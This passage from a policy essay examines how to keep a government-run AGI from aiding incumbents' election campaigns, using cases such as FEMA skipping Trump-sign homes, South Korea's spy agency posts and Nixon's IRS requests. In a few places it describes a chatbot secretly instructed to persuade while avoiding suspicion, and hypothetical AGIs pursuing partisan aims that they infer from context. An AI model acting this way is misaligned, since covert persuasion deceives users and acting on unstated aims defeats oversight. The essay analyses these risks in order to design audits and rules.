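*Government transfers and political support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) studied a Uruguayan cash programme that admitted households according to a poverty score. It compared households on either side of the cut-off and found that recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. *When populists deliver on their promises* (Gromadzki, Sałach-Dróżdż and Brzeziński, 2024) compared Polish municipalities that received different amounts from a large cash benefit. Each $100 per resident added nearly two percentage points to the ruling party's vote share.

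Other studies found that social programmes won incumbents no support, or lost them some. *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?* (Imai, King and Velasco Rivera, 2020) examined two large Mexican programmes, one for health insurance and one for poverty relief, and found that neither affected support for the incumbent party. *Undermining Clientelism with Collective Confidence* (Phillips, 2025) compared recipients of Brazil's Bolsa Família cash benefit with eligible households on its waiting list, and found that the two groups voted no differently. But where the programme reached more people, both recipients and non-recipients turned against local incumbents. Phillips suggests that a secure income made it safer to oppose politicians who trade favours for votes.

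Good policy can lose votes for the party that enacts it. According to *The politics of policy reform* (Sandholtz 2023), a Liberian school reform improved learning but antagonised teachers, and it cut the incumbent party's share of the presidential vote by three points.

A benefit can also change who votes. Oregon used a lottery to offer Medicaid to low-income adults who had not previously qualified. Pacific Standard's *How Medicaid Expansion Could Improve Political Participation* reports that this raised turnout by about 2.5 percentage points in the 2008 presidential election. A party that expected these people to support it would gain from a reminder to enrol, even one with no political content.

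The premise is therefore too strong as written. Successful policies sometimes help the party responsible for them at the polls, sometimes have no effect, and occasionally hurt it. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that legitimate work often changes votes, and these studies support that claim well enough.

### What an effect threshold would have to measure

Adding a threshold could rescue the effect test. The rule would then forbid only uses of the system that moved votes by more than, say, one and a half points.

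The first difficulty is measurement. The Mexican health insurance study was part of one of the largest randomised social experiments ever run. In an appendix, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2018) use results from 129 clusters of voting precincts to estimate that the programme changed the incumbent party's vote share by −0.9 points, with a standard error of 2.2. The approximate 95 per cent range (two standard errors either side) runs from −5.3 to 3.5 points. The incumbent party won the 2006 presidential election by half a point, and the experiment could not have detected an effect that small.

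Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. The researchers would have needed about 77 times as many clusters, or roughly 10,000, to reduce the standard error here from 2.2 to 0.25, which is small enough to detect a half-point effect. Data errors can matter just as much. An earlier analysis of Mexico's poverty programme matched villages to precincts by name. In one case it added a place with more than 100,000 people to a precinct whose actual villages, in the corrected data, had fewer than 100 between them.

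A threshold would also rank some cases wrongly. Set at one and a half points, it could forbid the Polish cash benefit in a municipality that received $100 per resident, yet allow the secret instruction in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Most people would want the opposite result, since the covert effort's weak effect doesn't make it acceptable.

The rule would also have to specify when to measure the effect. Hackenburg's team contacted participants again five to ten months after the AI conversations and found that the average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation that would break the rule if measured on polling day might therefore comply if measured months later. An AGI could forecast effects instead of measuring them, but past studies have produced conflicting results even on whether a good policy gains or loses votes, so its forecasts might be no more reliable.

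Enrolment is much easier to measure than votes because the insurance office knows exactly who signed up, while the ballot is secret. Suppose the office randomly sends 20,000 households a plain reminder and another 20,000 the same reminder with "This administration lowered your costs" at the top. If about 30 per cent enrol, the comparison would measure the difference in enrolment to within roughly one percentage point. If the extra sentence makes no difference, the office no longer has an administrative reason to include it.

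The experiment could also show that mentioning the president raises enrolment. Perhaps the president's supporters distrust government insurance and enrol more readily when they learn that the president backs it. An official would then have a good reason to include the sentence. A rule could require the office to try a nonpartisan alternative, such as an endorsement from local doctors, before considering an exception. It should also bar the office from recording what recipients think of the administration, because collecting those opinions would make the experiment campaign research as well.

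### Reading purpose from instructions

The fourth premise is false for messages such as "Elect him in November", whose purpose is clear without access to an official's thoughts. But it holds for the deadline reminder and the savings claim, as it did for the heating-subsidy letter.

One reply is that the operator of an AI system can record the system's instructions. There is no such record of a minister's motives unless the minister writes them down or tells someone.

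A recent case shows how useful such records can be. In April 2025, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had more than 1,400 humanities grants cancelled. According to the SDNY Blog, they had given ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The government argued that any discrimination by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument, noting that DOGE had chosen the tool and "formulated the prompt", and held that ChatGPT was the government's instrument.

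The evidence was unusually plain. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the lead DOGE officials admitted under questioning that they had used ChatGPT this way. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS 2026), one of the plaintiffs, reports that the court released spreadsheets showing how DOGE had classified the grants. The plaintiffs would have had a harder time proving their case if human reviewers had applied the same criterion from memory.

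The DOGE officials put their criterion in the prompt, but an official who expects an investigation will write "raise enrolment in these six towns" and leave out why those towns matter.

An official who hides a campaign purpose from an ordinary tool gets less useful help with the campaign, because the tool can't tailor its work to that purpose. Its messages might reach the right towns with the wrong arguments. An AGI could guess the purpose. It might notice that the official works for a minister in a close race, infer what would please them both, and write accordingly, without anyone having given an improper instruction. A rule therefore has to forbid the system from pursuing political aims that it infers, as well as those that someone states.

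Instructions to keep something secret can also reveal a purpose. No single reply from the covert chatbot would have proved that it was campaigning for or against basic income, but anyone who read its instructions would have known, partly because they included a direction to avoid suspicion. An agency running an enrolment drive has no reason to hide that it wants people to enrol. For auditors who can't see the instructions, Velez and colleagues suggest asking a chatbot the same questions over time and checking whether its answers become more political. The reliability of logs is a separate problem, but a recorded instruction makes a purpose test far more practical than it was for human officials.

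### A candidate discussed during a medical test

A case from February 2026 shows political persuasion inside a public service. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Highlights Recent Hatch Act Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes a federal employee who gave a patient a mental health diagnostic test on Election Day. During the test, which took nearly three hours, the employee repeatedly expressed support for a presidential candidate and questioned the patient's opposing views. The employee also expressed hope that she would reconsider her choice by the end.

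The patient was so surprised that she wondered whether the remarks were part of the test, and they distracted her so much that she had to retake it. The employee accepted a 21-day unpaid suspension for using official authority to affect an election and for engaging in political activity on duty.

This was an easy case legally, and it would have been easy under a content test too. It's a useful model because it shows why the setting matters. The same remarks from a stranger at a bus stop would only have annoyed the patient. Here, she could not leave without giving up the diagnosis she had come for, she had reason to care what the employee thought of her, and she could not tell where the service ended and the politics began.

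A service chatbot would have many of the same advantages over its users. For example, after a woman applying for disability payments describes her condition, a government assistant might tell her that payments have risen under the current government and ask whether she has thought about what a change of government would mean for her. Both might be relevant to her life. But she may reasonably wonder whether her answer will affect her claim, so she has a reason to agree with the assistant whatever she believes. The Hatch Act doesn't bind the assistant, so a separate rule for AI must do so.

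The rule for a service chatbot can be strict. The chatbot should never bring up parties, candidates or an election result while someone is seeking a service, though it could still announce polling hours if that were its job. If an applicant asks which government introduced a payment, it can answer in a sentence and return to the form. If she asks which party would protect the payment, it can tell her that it doesn't advise on voting and point her to the parties' published plans.

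Such a rule would probably affect ordinary users very little. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with its Claude chatbot in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Election questions might be more common on a government benefits service, but most people using it still want to know about their benefits.

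The difficult questions are about policy. An applicant might ask, "Is it true that they're going to cut this?" If parliament is considering a bill that would cut the payment, a useful assistant has to say so. It can describe the bill, its current status and the date of any change, as it would for a bill that raised the payment. It should not add that the opposition wrote the bill unless the applicant asks. A good check is whether the assistant would give the same kind of answer if the governing party had proposed the cut.

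### South Korea's spy agency and the 2012 election

The American employee had no official reason to discuss a candidate. A case is harder to judge when a government body can connect its political messages to its real duties, as South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) tried to do after the December 2012 presidential election.

According to Yoo's *Former South Korean Spy Chief Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison*, agency staff posted about 110,000 messages on Twitter, online forums and other sites before the vote. Many portrayed opponents of the ruling party's candidate, Park Geun-hye, as sympathetic to North Korea. Park narrowly beat Moon Jae-in. The agency defended the posts as security work, and countering North Korean propaganda was part of its job.

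Eight months before the election, the agency's director, Won Sei-hoon, reportedly told a meeting that psychological operations against North Korea were important, but that those "against the South Korean public are pretty important, too" (Snopes, 2017). An AGI might receive the same idea as a standing instruction to "counter hostile narratives among the public". If it found that opposition supporters were more open to talks with the North, it could end up attacking the opposition while appearing to follow that instruction.

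The courts disagreed on whether Won had broken election law. Ynetnews' *Ex-S. Korean spy chief sent to prison over election scandal* reports that a district court first convicted him only under the law that bans the intelligence service from politics, and gave him a suspended sentence. In February 2015 the Seoul High Court also convicted him of breaking election law and sentenced him to three years. It said he had neglected "the duty of political neutrality", according to DW's *South Korea jails former spy chief* (2015). The Supreme Court ordered a new trial that July.

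Won was eventually sentenced to four years, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in April 2018. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lesson from the ruling* reports that 11 of the court's 13 justices agreed that Won had broken both laws by having agents support the ruling party's candidate and smear the opposition's. According to the Ujasusi Blog's *South Korea*, a court in a later case about other political meddling called Won's actions "irrelevant to national security".

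Anyone drafting an AI rule can usefully compare the two laws. The ban on political activity by the intelligence service produced a conviction at the first trial, while the election charge needed several more years of litigation. A flat ban suits bodies such as intelligence services, which have little legitimate reason to influence domestic opinion about parties, but it would work badly for a health ministry, which has to talk to the public about policies that parties disagree on.

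As GAO did with the Education Department's media analysis, investigators can test the agency's security defence by asking what official use each attack on a candidate had. A warning that a particular account belonged to North Korean agents would have protected voters whichever candidate the account supported. A post calling the opposition candidate a North Korean sympathiser did not protect them, and because the agency hid its authorship, voters could not take its interests into account.

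An AGI's posts have to be checked before they go out. South Korean courts took more than five years to reach a final judgment on the 2012 campaign. By then Park had become president and lost office over a separate scandal, and Moon had replaced her.

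## Targeting voters versus targeting people who need a service

A neutral message can still serve a campaign if the government sends it mainly to people whose votes it wants. A rule for a state-controlled AGI therefore has to cover how the system chooses recipients as well as what it tells them. Voter targeting means choosing whom to contact, or what to tell them, based on how they will probably vote or how easily their vote could change. Outreach by need means contacting people because they qualify for a service, have not received it, or need it in another language.

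Targeting voters and targeting people who need a service can produce similar lists, so a definition has to depend on how the system made the list, specifically its inputs and its objective. The inputs are the information the system used about each person. Campaigns use party, past turnout, predicted vote and predicted ease of persuasion. The objective is what the system tries to maximise, such as completed benefit claims or the ministry's approval rating.

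Checking only the inputs misses some voter targeting. A ministry could remove all electoral data and then tell its AGI to raise approval of the government as much as possible. The system would look for people whose opinion is easiest to change, using only age, income and past complaints, and many of them would be undecided voters. Checking only the objective also misses some targeting, because an official could ask the system to maximise claims and then add a party-preference score "to help set priorities".

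An election office that explains how to register may reasonably use turnout records to start with people who have not voted recently, because reaching them is its job. It should contact all of them, whichever party they are likely to support. A benefits office has no similar reason to know who voted.

### Proxy variables

A database still contains political information after its party column is deleted, because postcode, age and benefit history can each stand in for party as a proxy variable. In a country where most people over 70 support the governing party, an instruction to phone the over-70s first works much like an instruction to phone the party's supporters first.

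A ban on proxies for voting preference would stop most outreach, because nearly everything an agency knows about people has some connection with how they vote. Age is one such proxy, but people over 70 may also be the least likely to claim a benefit online. To check whether age helps it find people who need the service, the agency can use last year's records to predict who failed to claim, once with age and once without it. If the predictions are noticeably worse without age, the agency has a reason to keep using it. Otherwise it should drop it.

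An AGI could combine a dozen harmless variables into a score that predicts votes better than any one of them. Auditors would have to test the score as well as its inputs, by checking whether it correlates with local election results more strongly than differences in need can explain.

### Phoning 100,000 people out of a million

Suppose 1,000,000 people have not claimed a benefit, and the agency can phone only 100,000 of them. A fifth of the million live in closely contested districts. The unclaimed amounts are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000 per person, both in those districts and elsewhere.

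If the system ranks people by unclaimed money, it phones everyone with more than $1,800 unclaimed. They make up a tenth of the people in each kind of district, so 20,000 calls go to contested districts and 80,000 go elsewhere.

Now suppose the system multiplies the unclaimed amount by 1.25 for anyone in a contested district, because votes there are worth more to the governing party. The cut-off becomes a score of 1,875, which a person in a contested district reaches with $1,500 unclaimed and a person elsewhere reaches with $1,875. The system now phones a quarter of the people in contested districts and a sixteenth of the people elsewhere, or 50,000 people in each group.

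| How the system selects people | Calls to contested districts | Calls elsewhere | Unclaimed money reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| By unclaimed money | 20,000 | 80,000 | $190 million |
| By unclaimed money, weighted by electoral value | 50,000 | 50,000 | $184 million |
| By unclaimed money, if contested districts are poorer | 50,000 | 50,000 | $206 million |

The weighting raises the contested districts' share of the calls from a fifth to a half, yet the calls reach only 3 per cent less unclaimed money. An agency that judged the phone drive by its total results would hardly notice the change.

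An auditor can expose the difference by removing the 1.25 electoral weighting, running the same program on the same people and comparing the two lists. About 70,000 names appear on both. The other 30,000 calls originally went to people in contested districts with between $1,500 and $1,800 unclaimed. In the rerun, those calls go to people elsewhere with between $1,800 and $1,875 unclaimed. These people had more to claim than those first called in their place, and only the electoral weighting explains why they weren't called originally.

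The number of calls to each kind of district would not have proved this. In the table's last row, people in contested districts are poorer and can have up to $2,500 unclaimed, so an honest ranking also results in 50,000 calls to those districts. A journalist could not tell the honest agency from the dishonest one from the totals alone, but could with a rerun, because the honest agency's list would stay the same.

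A rerun is less reliable when an AGI makes the selection, because the AGI may have learned from news reports which districts had close elections. Deleting a column of data does not remove that knowledge, so the auditor should also hide place names or have a much simpler program repeat the ranking from the agency's written criteria.

A rerun can also miss a political choice made earlier, just as a content test can miss a council's reasons for cutting particular services. If an adviser orders a phone drive only for the benefit most common among undecided voters, the system can choose whom to phone entirely by need, and a rerun of the list would show no problem.

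### Skipping homes with Trump signs

Targeting usually means giving extra attention to politically useful voters or places, as the White House did with its 2006 "target list" of close races. But officials can also withhold a service from people because of the party they support.

In October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election, a crew from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) went door to door in Highlands County, Florida, helping survivors of Hurricane Milton apply for aid. According to the Office of Special Counsel's *Complaint for Disciplinary Action* (2025), the crew's leader, Marn'i Washington, told its members before their first day of canvassing to avoid homes with Trump campaign signs. Four days later, she sent them a list of "best practices" that included "avoid homes advertising Trump".

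Washington has defended the decision as a safety measure. Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (2026) reports her account that some survivors had threatened staff and that her team avoided only homes with both a Trump sign and another sign of hostility, such as a warning that the owner would shoot trespassers. Canvassers did face danger, often involving guns.

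The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) had good reasons to doubt this defence. Washington first gave the instruction before her crew had visited anyone, and nobody had filed a written report of a safety problem at a home with Trump signs. Her written message mentioned no other kind of sign. FEMA crews already avoided homes with loose dogs or "Shoot on Sight" signs, so existing practice would have kept them away from dangerous homes without any reference to Trump.

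OSC charged Washington with two violations of the Hatch Act. It argued that the instruction was political activity on duty, because Trump was a candidate. It also argued that she had used her official authority to affect an election, because she had directed that activity at her subordinates.

The complaint does not explain how skipping these homes would have lost Trump votes, and skipping them might just as easily have made the owners more determined to vote for him. OSC relied instead on the Act's purpose. Congress passed it after politicians had manipulated federal relief money, and the Supreme Court said in 1973 that employees must run government programmes "without bias or favoritism for or against any political party". On this reading, withholding a service because of someone's party is a partisan use even if it changes no votes.

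That is a sensible reading, but the second charge would be hard to apply to an AGI, because a system that planned the crew's route would not be Washington's subordinate. A rule for AI should forbid using party to decide who receives a service, without requiring proof that anyone meant to affect an election.

FEMA had already fired Washington when OSC filed the complaint, and the Merit Systems Protection Board does not appear to have ruled on it. Government Executive's *Office of Special Counsel resumes Hatch Act enforcement against former feds* (2025) reports that OSC ended its pause on new cases against former employees in December 2025, after an administrative law judge found that the Board has jurisdiction over such cases. Officials can therefore no longer count on avoiding a case by resigning.

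In August 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes FEMA, also concluded that the crew had broken the law. The crew had skipped 11 homes because of their Trump signs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FEMA crew broke law by skipping homes with Trump signs* (2026). FEMA canvassed 744,288 homes and other sites after two hurricanes, and its crews failed to contact 555,374 locations for reasons such as private property signs or safety concerns. Comparing totals would not have revealed 11 homes among more than half a million. Investigators could identify them because crew members had written down their reasons for skipping them, such as a "Trump flag".

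The DHS Privacy Office (2025) found that FEMA had violated the Privacy Act by recording survivors' political beliefs in those notes, and had done so as far back as Hurricane Ida in 2021. The office does not accept that the problem was isolated, but Deanne Criswell, who led FEMA during the Milton response, maintains that it was limited to one crew.

The Privacy Office recommended replacing free-text notes with standard menu options. This would protect survivors' privacy, but if crew members could only have chosen "safety concern" from a menu, the reason for skipping these homes might never have become known. The operator of an AI system could avoid this conflict by saving every instruction officials give the system while keeping no record of any household's politics.

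Government Executive reports that the inspector general could not determine whether politics had affected other disaster responses, partly because FEMA delayed access to its survey data. Keeping these records also requires funding. In September 2025 a contractor shut down the system behind them because Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had not acted on FEMA's request to fund the contract.

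The same article cites a much larger disparity in disaster aid. According to a media report from March 2026, President Trump had approved 89 per cent of disaster funding requests from states with a Republican governor and two Republican senators, but only 23 per cent from states with Democratic leadership. A gap that large deserves an investigation, but the percentages do not show how much damage each state suffered, and contested requests might differ from approved ones in other ways. Reviewers could learn more by reassessing the requests without knowing which states sent them.

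### Hungary's vaccine list

Government records can help a party even if nobody uses them to predict votes, because they contain people's contact details. Human Rights Watch's *Trapped in a Web* (2022) examines how this worked before Hungary's April 2022 election, which the governing party, Fidesz, won.

In December 2020, the government opened a website where people could register for a Covid-19 vaccine and agree to further contact. Human Rights Watch reviewed 16 emails the government sent to this list in 2021, and 14 of them were about vaccination. From January 2022, the emails turned to wages, tax cuts and politics. One in February misrepresented the opposition's position on the war in Ukraine. Another, sent six days before the election, told people how to vote in a referendum held on election day. The list reached about 6.5 million voters.

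The government sent these emails to everyone on the list, so it was not choosing recipients by their likely vote. Its advantage was having the list, since opposition parties had to collect contact details through petitions and signature drives.

A letter from the tax authority, sent only to families who had received a tax break for people with children, came closer to voter targeting. The letter, signed by Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, criticised cuts to family benefits under a former prime minister whose party was now in opposition. Receiving the tax break could be a useful sign that a family would care about that criticism. But the government also had a proper reason to write to these families, because a decree had ordered the tax authority to tell eligible people about the refunds. Rerunning the selection without electoral data would have produced the same list. The campaigning was in the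 wording, so prohibiting it would have required a rule on content as well as one on targeting.

Hungarian institutions disagreed about the February email. The election commission allowed it, but the Supreme Court ruled on 5 March that it violated the parties' right to equal opportunities. Six days later, the Constitutional Court annulled that ruling because it believed the government had a duty to explain its position on the war. The data protection authority found no unlawful use of data, because people had agreed to "subsequent contact".

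The government denies misusing personal data and also relies on this consent, though nobody disputes that it sent the emails. Human Rights Watch replies that such broad consent sets no real limit on how the data is used, and several people it interviewed felt they had to agree in order to get a vaccine. The organisation interviewed only nine people whose data had been misused, could not determine how common unwanted calls from the party were, and does not claim that any of this decided the election.

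A rule for an AGI should allow it to use contact details only for the service for which people gave them, even if a privacy notice allows more. Otherwise a government could list "subsequent contact" as a permitted use on every form and give its AGI a mailing list of nearly the whole electorate.

### The Privacy Act and predicted votes

The US Privacy Act of 1974 limits the political records that federal agencies may keep. An agency may not keep a record "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment", which protects free speech, religion and association, unless a statute expressly authorises the record, the person concerned authorises it, or it is pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity.

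The limit can apply even to papers outside an agency's formal filing system. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* describes a case brought by people who had applied for jobs at the department. They alleged that an official had searched online for applicants' political affiliations and attached printouts to the applications of those with liberal ties, to argue against interviewing them. Because the department had not preserved the papers, an appeals court held that a judge could infer that the papers would have helped the applicants' case. The same inference would be useful against an agency that deleted an AGI's logs.

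But the Act restricts records, which leaves a gap for predictions. A court might decide that the Act permits a forecast that a woman has a 68 per cent chance of voting for the opposition, because the forecast, unlike a note of her party membership, doesn't describe something she has done. An AGI could also calculate the forecast and use it to decide whom to phone without ever saving it. Another part of the Act limits agencies' records to information that is "relevant and necessary" to their lawful purposes. A benefits office would struggle to justify recording a predicted vote under that standard, but the standard wouldn't cover a forecast that was never saved.

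A rule for an AGI should forbid the government from predicting how individuals will vote, whether or not it stores the result. Auditors could still check for bias using published election results for each district.

### Federal collection of state voter rolls

US states keep the lists of registered voters. In many states, these lists include each person's party registration and the elections they voted in. Campaigns need this information. Since September 2025, the Justice Department has sued 30 states and the District of Columbia to obtain their complete rolls, including confidential information.

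The government says its purpose is to check that states follow federal election law and to stop noncitizens from voting. According to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026), courts had issued final rulings in 26 of these cases by mid-October 2026 and had dismissed the vast majority. Trump had appointed eight of the 26 judges. The first appeals court decision also went against the government, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information* (2026).

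The first seven lawsuits relied on laws that require states to keep accurate voter lists. Judges found that these laws give the federal government only limited power to enforce them. Later lawsuits relied on a 1960 civil rights law meant to expose the exclusion of Black voters. Judges held that the 1960 law covers registration documents but not the lists that states compile themselves, and that the government had not properly explained why it needed the data.

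Some judges also doubted the stated purpose. Judge Cathy Bissoon in Pennsylvania wrote that officials' own statements pointed to a national voter database "for potential weaponization in future elections". Preventing ineligible voting is still a legitimate aim, and a rule for an AGI could allow this while limiting the system to the data it needs. A citizenship check might require a name, a date of birth and an identity number, but it doesn't require a person's party or voting history.

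Checks of voter rolls can also be inaccurate. ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) reports that some state officials have found faulty data in SAVE, the Department of Homeland Security's system for checking citizenship. An error that removes an eligible voter from the rolls affects an election more directly than a letter would. Even accurate checks would become voter targeting if officials decided which counties to check first based on how they vote.

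Fraud checks and partisan aims can be closely connected, as a case at the Social Security Administration shows. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) describes a court filing about two members of the agency's DOGE team. A political advocacy group wanted them to compare state voter lists with Social Security records. According to the filing, the group hoped to find fraud and "to overturn election results in certain States". One team member signed an agreement to share data with the group, according to Government Executive's *DOGE officials face Hatch Act referrals for work with org* (2026). The agency referred both members for possible Hatch Act violations, but it is unclear whether the group received any data. An AGI could match the records in minutes, and an official could describe the job as a fraud check.

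Courts have stopped only part of the federal effort. Three weeks before the November election, News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026) reported that a judge had declared a project to send millions of voters' information to DHS illegal. But a Supreme Court decision had recently given states access to a DHS program for checking voters' citizenship. Election experts quoted in News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) expected this to have little immediate effect.

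President Trump has also ordered DHS and the Social Security Administration to use federal data to compile lists of eligible voters in each state. *Trump administration still pursuing federal voter lists for 2028 election* (Knutson, 2026) describes a 2 December filing in which the Justice Department calls the lists "not operational" but suggests that the government could still complete them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center is suing to stop the lists. It argues that the states decide who may vote, and that DHS centralised personal data without first telling the public. The government replies that there is no final decision for a court to review. No court has blocked the lists, but the judge in the case has ordered the government to give 30 days' notice before publishing them.

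## Opposition research and campaign strategy versus government analysis

Advisers who want to win an election need to know which rivals are vulnerable, which issues to raise and where to spend their time. An AGI can answer those questions in a memo that only a few people read. The tests for public messages don't work on this memo because it has no mailing date, no usual style to compare it with and no mailing list for an auditor to reproduce.

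Opposition research means gathering and analysing information about political rivals to defeat or discredit them. Campaign strategy means working out how a party or candidate can win votes, for example by choosing which seats to contest hardest or when to announce a promise. Both definitions depend on purpose, which officials can hide, and both activities resemble work that governments have to do.

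| Government task | Similar campaign work | Evidence that helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Vet a possible judge | Look for scandals in a rival's past | A post is vacant and the person has agreed to be considered |
| Answer a legislator's question about a dam | Find out how to attack the legislator over the dam | The answer goes to the legislator |
| Count the likely votes for a bill in the legislature | Forecast how the bill will change the next election | The event that the system forecasts |
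| Investigate a fraud complaint against a mayor | Search the mayor's records for any possible offence | The complaint came before the search |
| Assess threats to a candidate | Track the candidate's meetings and travel | The result stays with the protection team |

Protecting candidates is unusual because the government needs information that a campaign would also want. Bodyguards must know which route an opposition leader will take, for example. A rule therefore has to let them collect this information but prohibit them from passing it on.

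Vetting can also serve a campaign. The House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974), a collection of evidence for the impeachment inquiry into President Richard Nixon, describes how the White House aide John Caulfield obtained tax information about Lawrence Goldberg. Caulfield testified that he wanted to know whether Goldberg was solvent enough to take a job. The job was with Nixon's re-election committee, not the government.

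### Two pairs of near-identical requests

Suppose a housing official is about to testify before a Senate committee. She asks the system how a Senator Hale has voted on a rent bill and its amendments. A political aide asks for the same summary in order to attack Hale before an election. The system gives both the same list of seven votes.

The list does little harm because the votes are public. The requests start to differ when the witness and the aide each ask for more. The witness needs Hale's stated objections and good answers to the questions Hale is likely to ask. The aide wants Hale's most embarrassing quotation, the donors who gained from the fourth vote, and a reason for voters in Hale's state to care, none of which would help anyone answer a question at a hearing.

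Who made a request is weak evidence of whether it is for government analysis or opposition research, since the same press secretary may both prepare witnesses and attack opponents. The office's task is better evidence because the system can check whether there is a hearing, whether Hale sits on the committee, and whether the request also covers the other members. An honest witness would want to prepare for everyone who might ask a hard question, including members of the governing party.

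The data would be decisive only if the aide asked for something confidential, such as Hale's tax return. Where the result goes also matters, but it is harder to control. The ministry can log who opens the witness's brief, but logging won't stop someone from photographing the screen.

The exemption for work based solely on public records should cover only what a particular official task needs, such as a brief for a scheduled hearing. Exempting all such work would allow an incumbent with an AGI too much. The AGI could quickly compile a full profile of each of 200 opposition candidates from their speeches and votes, which would take a party's researchers months.

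Forecasts are harder to separate into government analysis and campaign strategy. Suppose a finance ministry plans to raise fuel tax and asks how the public will react. The system predicts that rural commuters will pay about $340 more a year, that most of them will oppose the change, and that many hauliers will start buying fuel across the border. The ministry can use all of this. It might add a rural rebate or raise the tax in two steps.

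An adviser then asks for the same forecast by constituency, sorted by the governing party's majority at the last election. The new table shows the party would lose nine marginal seats, but it doesn't help anyone design a better tax, because a driver's fuel bill doesn't depend on how close the last election was.

The finance minister could ask for both forecasts in one meeting, so who asks doesn't distinguish them either. The best evidence of electoral purpose is the addition of past election results. But those results are public, so an adviser who has the original forecast by postcode can add them in a spreadsheet, and banning the second table would achieve little. The ministry could reduce this problem by giving ministers figures only for broad groups, such as rural commuters, or by publishing the detailed forecast when it announces the tax, so that the opposition can make the same calculation.

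A breakdown by constituency is sometimes legitimate. An official trying to get the tax through the legislature has good reason to ask what a wavering member's constituents think of it, because the member will want to know too. That official would be using the breakdown to forecast the vote on the bill, whereas the adviser wanted to forecast the next election.

### The Nixon White House and tax records

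Nixon's aides tried to use the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) against his opponents. In a September 1971 recording quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, Nixon asked about the tax returns of three Democratic senators who might run against him and said, "There's a lot of gold in them thar hills." Other opposition research was more conventional. The Harvard Crimson's *Weicker Cites White House Abuse of IRS* reports a senator's account of 54 undercover investigations that a retired New York detective conducted for the White House, including three failed attempts to link Senator Edward Kennedy to "wild parties".

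In March 1970 Clark Mollenhoff, a White House lawyer, obtained an IRS report on an investigation of Gerald Wallace, whose brother George had run for president against Nixon in 1968. The request looked proper because Mollenhoff's job included looking into corruption in government, and he had the president's authority to obtain some tax returns. He questioned the order to get the report, but Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, assured him that the president wanted it. Mollenhoff gave the report to Haldeman. Three weeks later a newspaper column described the investigation and quoted confidential field reports.

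The IRS concluded that neither it nor the Treasury had leaked the material. Checks on the requester's identity and duties would probably have let this request through. The harm came from where the information went, which neither check would have revealed.

The largest request came two months before the 1972 election. John Dean, the White House counsel, gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of people who worked for or donated to Nixon's opponent, George McGovern, and asked the IRS to investigate them. Walters replied that this would be disastrous for the IRS and the administration. Treasury Secretary George Shultz told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe. Two weeks later Dean asked whether the IRS could investigate 50, 60 or 70 of the names. Walters and Shultz again did nothing.

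Little here would have failed an effect test, since a congressional staff investigation found no evidence that White House pressure had led the IRS to screen anyone's return. Most of the credit belongs to the officials who refused, including IRS Commissioner Johnnie Walters. If a government used an AGI to select audits, there might be no official in a position to refuse.

A purpose test would have been hard to apply because Nixon's aides gave innocent explanations for what they did. Haldeman testified that the White House used its lists of "enemies" to decide whom not to invite to events. He also said that aides might have passed on information that suggested a reason for an audit, which sounds like what any citizen with a tip would do. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy adviser, said he had complained because the IRS was delaying its audit of Lawrence O'Brien, the Democratic Party's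 chairman, until after the election. Years later he admitted that he had wanted the IRS to find something on O'Brien and "send him to jail before the election", according to The Conversation's *The weaponization of the federal government has a long history*. The audit had found only a small underpayment, which O'Brien promptly paid.

### A ban on the request itself

In 1974 the House Judiciary Committee accused Nixon, in an article of impeachment, of seeking confidential tax information "for purposes not authorized by law". Anyone trying to prove that has to establish what the purpose was. Congress later wrote a ban that doesn't require proof of purpose.

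The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 7217* (2023) bars certain people from requesting, "directly or indirectly", that an IRS officer or employee start or stop an audit or other investigation of "any particular taxpayer". The ban dates from July 1998 and applies to the president, the vice president, the staff of both their offices, and cabinet secretaries and others of the same rank, except the Attorney General. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the inspector general for tax administration. Wilfully making the request, or failing to report one, can bring a fine of up to $5,000 and up to five years in prison.

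A prosecutor does not have to show that the taxpayer was a rival or that anyone was thinking about an election. If this law had applied when Ehrlichman pressed for O'Brien's audit, his explanation about the delay would not have helped him, because he was still asking for an audit of a particular person. Going through the Treasury Secretary would not have helped either, because the ban includes indirect requests. The crime would have been complete when he asked, whatever the IRS found.

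Section 7217 bans asking the IRS to drop an audit as well as to start one, so it also covers favours to friends. In 1971 Caulfield sent the White House information about an IRS audit of the evangelist Billy Graham, and an aide passed it to Haldeman with the note "Can we do anything to help?" Haldeman wrote back that it was "already covered".

The drawback of this simplicity is that a president who learns of real tax fraud by an opponent cannot ask for an audit. That drawback seems small, because the IRS has its own ways of finding fraud and other people can still report it. The law also makes exceptions for a few written requests, such as forwarding a letter from a taxpayer who wants the IRS to look at his or her own case.

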